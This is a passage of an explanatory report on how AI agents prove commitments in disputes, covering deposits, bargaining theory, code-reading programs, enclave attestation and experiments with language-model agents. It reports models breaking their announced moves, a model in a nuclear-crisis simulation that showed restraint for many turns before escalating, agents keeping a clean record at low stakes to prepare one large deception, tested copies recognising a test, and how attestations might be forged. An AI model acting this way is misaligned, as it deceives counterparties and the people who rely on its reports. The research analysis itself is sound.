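Under Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, the evaluator's decision is final, and the evaluator can be the client, who gets the money back if the work fails. That client has a reason to reject good work. In the contract dispute, B has the opposite temptation. Once B has challenged A, it wants A to back down and would gladly keep quiet if A did. Backing down saves A 10 and saves B the cost of a fight. If the escrow company acts only on B's complaint, A has no reason to fear for its deposit.

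An independent evaluator can take a bribe. An irresolute A will pay at most 10 for a false ruling, however large its deposit, because it could fight and lose 10 instead. (An agent that lacks the means to fight might offer nearly the whole deposit.) One participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion argues that evaluators should post stakes of their own, and that they must stand to lose more than they would gain from corruption. Here the evaluator's stake must exceed 10 per ruling, or 100 per ruling if only one false ruling in ten is discovered. Like A, the evaluator can also overstretch its stake, for example by using it to back its rulings in 20 disputes.

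Recourse relies partly on outsiders to dispute false claims. A claim with clear evidence stands unless someone disputes it within a set period. The claimant and the challenger each post a bond, and the winner takes the loser's bond. If both bonds are 20 and checking costs 2, disputing a claim is profitable only if the claim is at least 55% likely to be false. If checking costs 20, disputing is never profitable. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that nobody will monitor small claims unless someone pays for it.

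Decisions are easier if the terms specify an event that anyone can verify. People can disagree about whether A has met a term like "A must defend its position vigorously", but they can check a court filing by its date and case number. A filing may be too easy, though, since A could file for 5 and withdraw the next day. A better event is a larger payment, such as 60 into a legal fund that A can't draw on for anything else.

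The terms should also say what happens if nobody reports anything. If the deposit goes back to A unless someone proves a breach, A gets it back even after a breach that nobody reports. A safer rule is that A loses the deposit unless, by a fixed date, it produces either B's signed surrender of the full prize or proof that A paid for the fight.

### A checklist for B

Before it treats a deposit as proof that A will fight, B should be able to confirm five things.

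1. The deposit is exclusive to this dispute. The escrow company confirms in writing that no other opponent has a claim on the same money, or a public record shows it.
2. It is large enough for all of A's exposures. That means more than 10 per dispute if B knows how much A values the prize and more than 60 if it doesn't, divided by the chance that someone will collect it.
3. Somebody else holds it. Neither A, its client, nor a company they control can release the money, and no insurer will refund it.
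4. The loss falls on a lasting owner. The owner has a legal name and other business to lose, and the terms cover copies, successors, and anyone else who settles for the client.
5. An observable event decides the outcome. The terms give a date and the proof required, and they do not depend on B to report that A gave in.

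## Holding out and offering terms when bound and unbound agents look alike

If B can't confirm those five things, it can still look at how A negotiates. Suppose A and B can now divide the prize in their contract dispute instead of settling it all or nothing. Each demands 0.6, so one will have to accept the other's terms and take 0.4. A says it is bound to its demand. Even without documents, B can see how long A holds out and how much A asks for.

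### How holding out sorts bargainers

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) gives the standard account of holding out. In its model, each bargainer has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it always demands the same share and never accepts less, perhaps because it is bound or simply determined. Ordinary bargainers lose by delay and can give in at any moment, but giving in means taking the smaller share. They therefore imitate the stubborn ones by making the same demand and waiting for the other side to give in. When both sides do this, the dispute becomes a contest of endurance.

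An impostor can't give in at a predictable moment, because its opponent would wait for that moment. Impostors therefore give in at random, at a steady rate that leaves the opponent indifferent between waiting and giving in. If they gave in faster, no opponent would yield to them, and if they gave in more slowly, every ordinary opponent would yield at once. Suppose B's discount rate is 0.1, so that whatever B is waiting for loses about 10% of its value to B with each period of delay.

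- By waiting, B puts off the 0.4 that it could have now. That costs it 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a period.
- If A gives in, B gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. If A gives in at a rate of λ a period, waiting brings B 0.2λ a period.
- The two are equal when λ is 0.2.

Abreu and Gul's formula gives the same answer. A's rate of giving in is

λ = *r*(1 − *a*) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

where *r* is B's discount rate, *a* is A's demand and *b* is B's. With the numbers above, that is 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2.

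Stubborn agents never give in, so B becomes more confident that A is stubborn as the impostors drop out. If B starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that A is stubborn, that estimate reaches 20% after 3.5 periods, 40% after 7, and 100% after 11.5, when only the stubborn 10% are still holding out. Either side may give in, so half of disputes end within 1.7 periods, and only the 1% in which both sides are stubborn never end.

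The sorting works, but the two sides together lose just over a fifth of the prize to delay. An impostor expects 0.4, exactly what it would have got by giving in at the start. A stubborn agent, which really is bound, expects slightly less, about 0.387, because it keeps holding out even against another stubborn agent. Burned money also leaves the bound agent slightly worse off than the impostor.

### What delay proves when waiting is cheap

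Now suppose that both sides are patient AI agents with a discount rate of 0.01. Each loses only 0.004 a period by waiting, so impostors give in at a rate of only 0.02. Sorting takes about 115 periods, ten times as long as with less patient agents, and provides the same evidence. The delay still uses up just over a fifth of the prize, since Abreu and Gul show that this loss does not depend on the discount rate.

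A period here is the time it takes for delay to reduce a deal's value by 10%. If the only loss is interest at 10% a year, a period is a year, and B would be sure of A after eleven and a half years. Making offers faster doesn't shorten the wait. Abreu and Gul prove that the outcome does not depend on who may make offers when, as long as both sides can make them often, so two agents that trade a thousand offers in a minute learn no more about each other than they could by waiting a minute.

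If only A is patient, B may yield to that patience without ever learning whether A is bound. Suppose A's discount rate is 0.01 and B's is still 0.1. Each side's rate of giving in depends on the other side's discount rate, so A's impostors give in at 0.2 and B's at 0.02. At those rates B would become certain that A was bound after 11.5 periods, while A would need 115 periods to become certain about B. That can't be stable, because an ordinary B would give in once it was sure about A, and A's impostors would foresee this and stop giving in shortly beforehand. Both sides have to become certain at the same moment, and B can catch up only by giving in 87% of the time at the very start. A then expects 0.575 of the prize and B 0.4.

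B may not know how patient A is. *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), describes a model in which one side might have either of two discount rates. When stubborn bargainers are very rare, that side does as well as if everyone knew it was the patient type, though this result can fail if it can also delay its opening demand. An AI agent could therefore benefit if the other side thinks it might be patient, even when its client is in a hurry.

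An AI agent's instructions can also set its patience. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiments, the prompt gave each agent figures for how much both sides discounted the future. The experimental conditions explained part of the variation in how the agents split the gains, and those figures accounted for 90% of that part. Liang and Xu point out that the client can choose the prompted figure freely, whatever its real cost of delay.

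The delay also varied with the model. Two copies of GPT-5.2 negotiated for 2.68 rounds on average, and two copies of Qwen3-Max for 3.75. No agent had bound itself to a demand, so an opponent's slowness may only reflect which model its client uses. B should look at what waiting costs the client, such as interest, legal fees or an idle factory, and ignore how patient the agent seems.

The two sides can also agree to make delay expensive. If A's client had to give 0.036 of the prize to charity for every period the dispute lasted, waiting would cost A 0.04 a period, as much as it costs B. A would lose the advantage of its patience, and sorting would take 11.5 periods again. The fee has to be in the contract before any dispute arises, because a patient agent has no reason to agree to one later.

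An agent with many disputes has another reason to hold out. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) puts one bargainer in Abreu and Gul's contest against several opponents. If the bargainer gives in to one, the others learn that it is not stubborn. It can then no longer win by waiting, so it may lose every open dispute. An impostor with 20 public disputes might hold out against B to protect its position in the other 19.

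### What a modest demand reveals

A can do better by demanding less. If A lowers its demand from 0.6 to 0.55 while B still demands 0.6, and both have a discount rate of 0.1, B loses less by giving in than before. A's impostors then have to give in faster, at a rate of 0.3, to keep B willing to wait. B would therefore become convinced sooner that A is bound, and it responds by giving in at the start 23% of the time. A's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.434.

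Abreu and Gul's stubborn bargainers can't choose what to demand, but a client that binds its agent usually can. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets them choose and finds that their demands may then reveal who is bound. In one example, half of all bargainers are stubborn and ask for a third of the prize, while the flexible half ask for four fifths. A flexible bargainer that meets a stubborn one gives in immediately and takes the remaining two thirds. Two stubborn bargainers have compatible demands and split the prize equally.

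Neither type gains by copying the other's demand. A flexible bargainer expects 0.433 from its high demand and would expect 0.417 from the modest one. A stubborn bargainer can't back down, so if it demanded four fifths, it would deadlock permanently whenever it met another stubborn one, which happens half the time.

In this example, only two flexible bargainers ever keep each other waiting, so a long delay proves that neither is bound, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model it is evidence of the opposite. Sanktjohanser also finds equilibria in which both types make the same demands. If 10% of bargainers are stubborn, both types may choose at random between demanding a third and demanding four fifths, in slightly different proportions. B therefore can't interpret a modest demand or a long delay unless it knows something about how bound agents in its market usually behave.

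### Imitation in the laboratory

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested whether people imitate stubborn opponents. Participants announced demands, and then either side could give in at any time. Some opponents were computers that never moved from a fixed demand, and participants did not know whether they were facing one. Participants made the computer's demand more often than a control group that faced only other people, as Abreu and Gul's theory predicts. However, many still asked for an equal split, and on the whole participants made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts.

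Delay is weaker evidence of stubbornness in longer conflicts. In the example with a discount rate of 0.1, B should be certain after 11.5 periods that A is stubborn. But if agents gave in at half the predicted rate, 32% of all agents would still be holding out then. Only 10% are stubborn, so B would be right about A less than a third of the time.

A good alternative may protect B better than patience does. Fanning and Wolitzky discuss a result by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel in which each side can walk away and get more than a stubborn opponent offers. Suppose either side could get 0.45 elsewhere. Neither would accept 0.4 from an opponent it believed to be stubborn, so pretending to be stubborn would only drive the opponent away. Ordinary bargainers therefore have no reason to pretend, and they agree at once on roughly equal shares. In a laboratory test by Heggedal and colleagues, such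 alternatives made participants pretend less, but they walked away too often and bargaining was no more efficient.

### When a bargainer can call in an arbiter

An arbiter can make an agent's inaction informative even if the agent loses nothing by waiting. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) adds a court or arbitrator to Abreu and Gul's contest. Its stubborn bargainers also have a good case, which the arbiter would recognise. In the simplest version, only A can issue an ultimatum, which forces B to give in or go before the arbiter. An A with a good case gets the chance to issue one at random times and always takes it. An impostor can bluff with an ultimatum at any time.

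Suppose that an A with a good case would call the arbiter at a rate of 0.5 a period, and that impostors never bluffed. If B starts with a 10% belief that A has a good case, four periods without an ultimatum would reduce it to 1.5%. Impostors do bluff in equilibrium, so the lack of an ultimatum is weaker evidence against A. They bluff more and more often until B itself looks so likely to have a good case that bluffing is no longer worthwhile, and then they stop. While impostors are issuing ultimatums at a higher rate than an A with a good case would, the lack of one makes B more confident that A has a good case.

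Being able to call the arbiter can help or hurt an impostor. Ekmekci and Zhang find that it may help only an impostor whose initial reputation is neither very strong nor very weak. When stubborn bargainers are very rare and many demands are possible, it never helps, and it can cancel the advantage of patience. Without an arbiter, bargainer A with a discount rate of 0.01 would get 91% of the prize from bargainer B with a rate of 0.1. If chances to call an arbiter come at a rate of 0.1 per period, A gets 50%, as if its discount rate were also 0.1.

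B therefore benefits from agreeing in advance on an arbiter that A can reach quickly. But the arbiter judges whether A's case is good, and A may be bound to defend a bad one. A would then not want to call the arbiter, so even if A doesn't call, it may still hold out.

### Why a hidden ability to keep a promise earns nothing

A promise raises a similar problem, because a sender that can keep it looks the same as one that can't. In Li's example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate *r*. The investor chooses an amount *i* to lend, which costs the investor *i* + *i*²/2, and the loan is worth 2*i* to the borrower. The borrower then either repays *i* + *ri* or defaults, in which case a court gives its assets to the investor. Only the borrower knows what those assets are worth.

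Suppose first that the investor knows the borrower's assets. An investor who is sure of repayment gains most by lending an amount equal to the interest rate *r*, which leaves the borrower with *r* − *r*². The best rate for the borrower is 0.5, which earns it 0.25 and obliges it to repay 0.75. A strong borrower, with assets of 0.75 or more, can make that promise credibly. A weak borrower with assets of 0.39 cannot, because it would rather lose 0.39 than repay 0.75. The highest rate it can support is 0.3, at which it owes 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 and earns 0.21.

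If the assets are hidden, the weak borrower can also offer 0.5. An investor who mistook it for a strong borrower would lend 0.5, which is worth 1 to the borrower. The weak borrower would then default, lose 0.39 and keep 0.61. It would gain by copying any offer that attracted a loan of more than 0.3.

Burning money to stand out won't help the strong borrower. Being recognised would raise its earnings from 0.21 to 0.25, so it would burn at most 0.04. The weak borrower would gain 0.40 by passing for strong, so it would burn up to ten times as much. Burning money worked in the contract dispute because the honest agent there had more to gain from being believed than the impostor did.

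If both types made the same offer, with the investor allowing for some defaults, a strong borrower could gain by offering a lower rate. Suppose that 2% of borrowers are weak and that everyone offers 0.5. The investor lends 0.47. A strong borrower repays and earns 0.235, while a weak one defaults and earns 0.55. If one borrower offered 0.46 instead, even an investor convinced of its strength would lend it only 0.46. A weak borrower would then earn 0.53 by defaulting, which is less than before, but a strong one would earn 0.248, which is more, because the lower rate saves money only for a borrower that intends to pay it. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a strong borrower, so every strong borrower wants to make it, and the two types no longer make the same offer.

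Li proves that the same reasoning rules out every equilibrium in which some borrowers repay and others default on the same terms. Regardless of the share of weak borrowers, in every remaining equilibrium all borrowers offer 0.3 and earn 0.21, as they would if the investor knew they were weak. Li extends the result to cases where breaking a contract destroys value, such as when a government agency pays a fine instead of paying its supplier.

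The theorem relies on the intuitive criterion, which Fearon also used, and the last step above is open to an objection. If all strong borrowers moved to 0.46, the investor would infer that anyone still offering 0.5 was weak and lend them only 0.26, leaving them with 0.13. Weak borrowers would then move to 0.46 as well, so the new offer would no longer show that a borrower was strong. The arrangement with some defaults is also better for everyone in this example, including the investor. A market with few weak borrowers could plausibly keep that arrangement, so Li's result is safer as a warning about what hidden strength may be worth than as a forecast for every market.

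### Raising the worst case

If Li is right, higher average quality does not raise what honest agents earn. Suppose there are three kinds of borrower, with assets of 0.39, 0.56 and 0.75. If the investor could see their assets, the borrowers would earn 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25 respectively. With the assets hidden, they all earn 0.21. They would still earn 0.21 if the investor learned that only one borrower in a thousand was weak, or if the strongest borrower's assets doubled.

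A rating that identifies the weakest group would help the other two, which would both earn 0.24. The strongest would still get the terms that suit the weaker group rated with it. Li finds that when each extra grade makes a rating system more expensive, the best design sorts borrowers into ordered bands, like credit agencies' letter grades, and gives each borrower the terms that the bottom of its band can support.

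The weakest possible borrower matters a great deal in a market for AI agents, since almost anyone can send in an agent with no assets. If that borrower has assets of 0.01, it can support a rate of only about 0.01, and every borrower earns about 0.01. Li finds that the market shuts down if those terms are worse for the borrower than not dealing at all. A marketplace could raise everyone's earnings to 0.24 by requiring every agent to post a deposit of at least 0.56 that investors can see. An honest agent can also avoid the weakest agent's terms on its own by posting a visible deposit or letting a trusted outsider inspect it.

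### When the parties will deal again

In Li's model, the borrower deals with the investor once. Li notes that earlier studies of long-running relationships found instead that hidden commitment power does affect the terms. Li suggests that the difference comes from either the repeated dealing or the way those studies choose among several possible equilibria.

A borrower loses more by defaulting when it expects further deals. The weak borrower prefers default at a rate of 0.5 because defaulting loses it 0.39, while repaying takes 0.75. If default also cost it future business worth more than 0.36, it would repay. If it earned 0.25 a deal, with one deal in every period and none after a default, it would repay as long as it valued a deal next period at 59% or more of a deal now. An investor who knew this could accept the rate of 0.5 from both weak and strong borrowers.

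Patience makes delay a slow source of evidence, but it is an advantage here. To a borrower with a discount rate of 0.01, the future deals are worth about 25, far more than the 0.36 needed. But the patience has to be the client's own, and the client must be unable to return under a new name. The investor also has to know that the future business exists. If only the borrower knows how many more deals it wants, the investor again can't tell how much the borrower would forfeit.

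## Inspecting the agent and testing its conduct

In Li's model, a strong borrower earns no more than the weakest one because the investor can't tell them apart. An agent could avoid that problem by letting the other side look inside it, provided that an impostor can't fake what the other side sees. Like the supervised work trial in Vaccari's model, this evidence would be easy for an honest sender to provide and hard for a dishonest one to produce with AI. Software seems well suited to this because a program is made of the rules that will govern its decisions, and a human negotiator has no way to show anyone such rules.

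### Agents that read each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described the ideal case in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) explains it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

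In Tennenholtz's version, each player hands in a program that plays for them and can read the other player's program. One program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players hand it in, both get 2. If one player hands in anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

Readable code would also help an irresolute agent in the contract dispute, which would otherwise rather fake a binding than bind itself. It can't fake one if B can read the program that will answer a challenge. B then always challenges a program that backs down, so that program earns 0, while one that fights earns 78. The irresolute agent therefore submits a program that fights.

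Matching code exactly is a brittle test, since one extra blank line would make a program fail it. A program could instead run the other program to see what it will do, but if the other program does the same, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld, whose work DiGiovanni and Clifton extend, solved this by having each program cooperate without running the other in a small random share of cases. Sooner or later one of the nested simulations reaches such a case and stops, and its answer passes back up the chain. A cheat can exploit these cases, but in DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, if the share is 1%, cheating gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

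### Showing a secret only to an agent that will not misuse it

DiGiovanni and Clifton's main contribution concerns private information. In one of their examples, a country offers to split a territory with a neighbour whose army may be weak or strong. Inspectors could find out which, but they would also learn where the neighbour is vulnerable, and the first country could then attack there. A strong neighbour may therefore refuse inspection, and the two go to war over a territory they could have divided peacefully. A could face the same problem in the contract dispute, because the documents that prove it is ready for court also show B's lawyers the weaknesses in its case.

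DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that reads the other side's program and discloses its own secret only if the other program will then carry out the agreed terms. Otherwise it keeps the secret and takes whatever action punishes the other side most. They prove that agents with this ability can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure while the others punished it. These outcomes include peaceful settlements that agents can't reach if they can only disclose unconditionally.

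They call this an idealised standard that no current AI system or human institution meets. One difficulty is that anyone who reads an agent's code may also be able to read its secrets before any condition applies. They suggest that each agent place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read one another's code and report only what the agents' programs allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

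*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a version that current hardware could support. An agent examines a secret inside a protected part of a computer chip and deletes it if no deal follows. A could let B's agent study A's case file this way. If the talks failed, B's lawyers would learn only that B had turned down the deal.

### Whether the code on show is the code that runs

These schemes work only if the code that B reads is the code that runs, nobody can change it afterwards, and B understands it. Attestation addresses the first requirement and part of the second. Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The processor can sign a statement that a particular program is running there, and anyone can check the signature. Intel, AMD and Arm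 have all produced this technology. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed NVIDIA's chips by no more than 7%, so an honest agent can obtain an attestation with little loss of speed.

Forging an attestation is harder, though not impossible. Researchers have extracted information from enclaves by observing side effects of the computation, such as its timing and memory use. If an attack leaked the processor's signing key, anyone holding it could attest to programs that never ran. The cost would vary with the chip and the attacker, but most of it would go into the first forgery, and later ones would be almost free.

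As with any other proof of binding, forging an attestation pays only if the extra cost over getting an honest one is less than 2 per dispute. If breaking the chip costs 10,000, an impostor needs about 5,000 disputes to recover that cost. That may be far too many for a human lawyer, but an AI agent that settles small claims in bulk could handle them.

An attestation shows which program is running but not whether that program decides anything. If A's client can settle with B by email, a program that never yields doesn't commit the client. The program needs control of something that matters, such as a legal fund of 60 that it pays to A's lawyers as soon as B challenges. Once the lawyers have the money, dropping the case saves nothing, and even an irresolute client would rather continue, for an even chance of winning 100. Control of the fund also protects B if the client attests to one program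 and later runs another, because the replacement wouldn't have the key to the fund. If the program has no such control, B should ask for a fresh attestation just before deciding.

Other designs fix the promise and leave the agent free to change. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the provider records on a blockchain the payout it will owe and a fingerprint of the rule for deciding whether it has broken its promise. The provider can't quietly weaken the terms later, but a user whose agent misbehaves gets only compensation. ERC-8004, the registration standard for AI agents, is designed to match the check to the amount at risk. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, client ratings are meant for small jobs. Larger jobs can be checked by attestation, by a mathematical proof that a given model produced the output, or by outsiders who repeat the work with their own money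 at stake.

### Whether anyone can read a neural network

B also has to understand what it reads. A rule like "if challenged, fight" is easy to understand, but most AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Leskelä points out that early discussions of AI safety often imagined compact, elegant minds that could check each other's source code, whereas trained networks may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to reading each other, but two AI systems trained in different ways by different companies may have less in common. DiGiovanni and Clifton likewise doubt that independently trained agents will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

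Leskelä suggests that this could change if transparency is advantageous, since a capable system might rebuild itself in a form that others can read. The first very capable AI systems would then be poor at making commitments, but their successors would be good at it. Even a readable agent could cheat by secretly changing something in its surroundings before the inspection.

More hopefully, B may not need to read A's network if it can run it. Suppose B has a copy of A and an attestation that the same network will handle the dispute. B could then challenge the copy in a thousand mock disputes. If the copy always fought, B could be 95% confident that it backs down in fewer than 0.3% of such cases. Leskelä's comparison to a worm that researchers still mostly don't understand, though it has only 302 neurons, is weak. Biologists have the worm's wiring diagram but not the strength of each connection,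 whereas anyone with a copy of a network has every number in it.

The result covers only disputes like the mock ones. The copy may recognise a test, or it may behave differently when it faces a real deadline or a message that B did not try. The main question is whether hiding an intention is easier than finding one, which Leskelä treats as open. Testing also carries a risk for A, because B could use the copy to find out the lowest offer that A would accept. A would therefore prefer a neutral party to run the tests and report only whether the copy fought.

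Leskelä considers a more ambitious version of such a neutral party, a system with far more computing power than the agents it examines. The agents would build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it. Its benefits might not cover its running costs. Suppose that a fight in the contract dispute costs B 60 as well, and that half of all agents are resolute. Verification prevents 80% of the fights with resolute agents, which saves the two sides an average of 96 in each dispute with a resolute agent. But it also lets irresolute agents bind themselves, and they then fight 20% of the time instead of giving way, which costs the two sides an average of 24 in each dispute with an irresolute one. The average saving across all disputes is 36, so an examination that cost more than that would waste money overall.

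A less demanding arrangement would build on existing trust. In Leskelä's example, agent A trusts agent B because they share many components, and B trusts agent C because they have dealt with each other before. B can then vouch for A and C to each other.

Inspection works better for promises than for threats, because it needs the other side's cooperation. Leskelä notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. An investor who might lend to A wants to know whether A will repay, but B, who might challenge A, may prefer not to know whether A is bound to fight. If B never looks at proof that A is bound and always challenges, an irresolute agent gets −10 if it binds itself and 0 if it doesn't, so no irresolute agent binds itself. However, B then has to fight every resolute agent it meets. Simple mechanisms that are visible without cooperation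 are an exception, and Leskelä thinks them well suited to destructive threats but too crude for most trade contracts.

### How models treat their own announcements

If B can't inspect A, it can still look at how A has behaved. The ten-round experiment by Shi and colleagues provides unusually detailed evidence on this. Its agents planned privately, announced their moves one after another, and then chose. The experiment covered 126 combinations of game and group, 18 with five copies of one model and 108 with a mix of two models.

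In groups of identical agents, agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. For GPT-5.2 alone, the range was 15.3% to 96.7%. Agents had mostly planned their breaches in private. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where one player must take a loss for the rest. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were in the private plan, so it seems to have changed its choice after hearing the others. The models also generated the private plans as text, so the plans may not reveal what produced the move.

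Agents can break an announcement without trying to cheat. In the game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of five Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 a round, almost the most a group can earn if everyone orders the same dish. Groups of five GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% by announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, and earned 2.00.

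Conduct also changed between rounds and depended on the other players. In the same game, Claude agents playing with copies of themselves broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. GPT-5.2 agents playing with their own copies broke at least 90% in all ten rounds. But when Shi and colleagues mixed the two models, both had become truthful by the fourth round, and their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. Their earnings stayed at 2.00 because they all still ordered the expensive dish and had only started announcing it truthfully. Keeping such an announcement required no sacrifice, since the expensive dish was each agent's best choice anyway.

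The models also differed in whether they treated announcements as binding. Llama relied on the others' announcements, while GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved as if announcements were just talk. This hurt Llama even more with Claude than with GPT-5.2. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, it earned −0.10. If A and B run on models from different companies, one may treat "I will fight if challenged" as a pledge while the other treats it as just talk, so it would help them to agree at the start which statements are binding.

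### A record of restraint before a strike

The stakes also matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides publicly announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models also rated each other's credibility.

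Opponents rated how well each model's recent actions had matched its announcements. They rated Claude and GPT-5.2 "highly credible" about half of the time and Gemini about a fifth of the time. Claude had announced its mild actions in advance 84% of the time, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of its actions from the middle of the scale and 60% of those at the top. Opponents could see the record of earlier turns but still failed to adapt.

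GPT-5.2 received the highest rating for following through on its stated objectives. In games without a deadline, however, it reliably showed restraint. Opponents concluded that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline.

One of those wins was against Gemini, in a game where GPT-5.2 had kept its actions restrained for 18 turns, sometimes after announcing much harsher ones. On the turn before the end, it announced a nuclear step but took a conventional one. Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said. GPT-5.2 then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, and a rule that simulates accidents turned this into all-out nuclear war. Payne leaves open whether the earlier restraint was a deliberate set-up or the deadline simply changed how the model behaved. Either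 way, Gemini's forecast was based on 18 turns in which GPT-5.2 had less to lose by holding back than it did on the last turn.

In Payne's simulations, threats did little by themselves. After a nuclear-level action, opponents reduced their own level of escalation only 25% of the time, and the few threats that worked came from players that had already carried one out. The simulations were a few games played by models that are no longer the newest, under rules that rewarded territory. Still, they show that a credibility rating means little without knowing what the agent is credible about, since an agent known for doing what it says may have announced only concessions.

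### What a good record proves

Leskelä expects most agents to be honest while the stakes are low if they think the stakes will rise, whether or not they would be honest in the case that matters. A clean record in small cases may therefore be preparation for one large deception.

Suppose A has carried out five small threats, each of which left it 2 worse off than backing down would have. An impostor could build that record by giving up 10, then use it to bluff in the contract dispute, where being believed is worth 80. B should judge the record, like any other signal, by what an impostor would have given up to build it, minus anything gained along the way. Forty-one such cases would be enough to deter a bluff, as would nine disputes as large as this one, in which an irresolute agent loses 10 by fighting. Cases where keeping its word suited A, including every honest announcement of the expensive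 dish, don't count, however many there are.

B should not ignore small cases altogether. If it did, no impostor would give up 10 to build a false record, so a good record would again be a sign of sincerity. The two effects balance when B believes agents with this record one time in eight, because an impostor then gains 10 on average from being believed, the same amount it gave up to build the record. Small cases also screen out agents that break their word for no good reason, as some models do.

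### What enforceable contracts change

Agents don't need to trust each other if something enforces their agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The players were six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. In the table, 0% means all players act selfishly and 100% means they all cooperate fully. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

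| Arrangement | Share of the gains from cooperation | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with their past moves on show | 32% | not measured |
| The same, plus the moves of their earlier partners | 23% | not measured |
| The same partners again and again | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with enforceable payments | 80% | 100% |

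The models wrote the proposals for mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. Contracts worked best at first, and showing players more of each other's history didn't help. When partners changed, the models were less cooperative toward a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than toward one with no history. An honest agent may therefore not benefit from its record, at least with these models.

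Contracts made agents deliver what they had signed, but some signed better terms than others. The Gemini version that answers without a reasoning step earned 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

The form of the contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026), pairs of identical agents crossed a small board of coloured squares. Each agent lacked the right chips for some squares and needed its partner to supply them. When the agents could only promise to do so, they broke 32% of the promises that came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

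Some pairs could instead agree on a contract that a program carried out. The contract listed who would pay for which square, and an agent that couldn't pay when its turn came scored zero. These programmed contracts raised the pairs' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Other pairs kept their agreement in ordinary language, and a separate model decided on each move whether the agreement covered it. On boards where both agents needed help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with ordinary-language agreements, 61% with no contract and 79% with programmed contracts.

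The informal contracts covered as many squares as the programmed ones, but agents with informal contracts made half as many further deals. When they turned a deal down, they nearly always gave the contract as the reason. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the loose wording made agents overconfident that they already had what they needed. B could make the same mistake with a deposit whose terms say only that A must "defend its position vigorously". Five of the six models played each board only once under each kind of contract, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

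Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested commitments among 15 depositors who could withdraw their money from a bank at any time. Without commitments, the bank failed in 77% of runs, although it would have survived if everyone had stayed. When depositors could form a coalition whose members agreed not to withdraw without notice, the bank failed in 26% of runs. Across the paper's financial settings, commitments that the bank or borrower paid for drew about half as much early participation as unpaid ones, so generous terms aren't necessarily the best way to get agents to commit.

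These experiments measure what agents gain from being able to commit. They don't show whether an agent can recognise a counterfeit, because the simulated environment enforces every contract and no agent can forge one. In the bank experiment, agents could choose what to disclose about their commitments but could not falsify what they disclosed.

### Agents that buy proof

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which AI agents burn money, post a forfeit or pay for an inspection to prove that they are bound by a commitment. The closest one concerns product quality. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, act as sellers and buyers in a simulated market. Before a sale, only the seller knew the item's quality. The seller could attach a warrant, a deposit that went to the buyer if the buyer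 challenged the description and the item turned out to be worse than advertised.

Suppose a good item costs 6 to make, a poor one costs 2, and anything advertised as good sells for 10. An honest seller earns 4 and a cheat earns 8. If the cheat has attached a warrant with a deposit of 5 and the buyer challenges the claim, the cheat earns only 3. The warrant therefore deters cheating if buyers challenge more than 80% of false claims. They have a reason to challenge whenever the deposit is larger than the fee for doing so.

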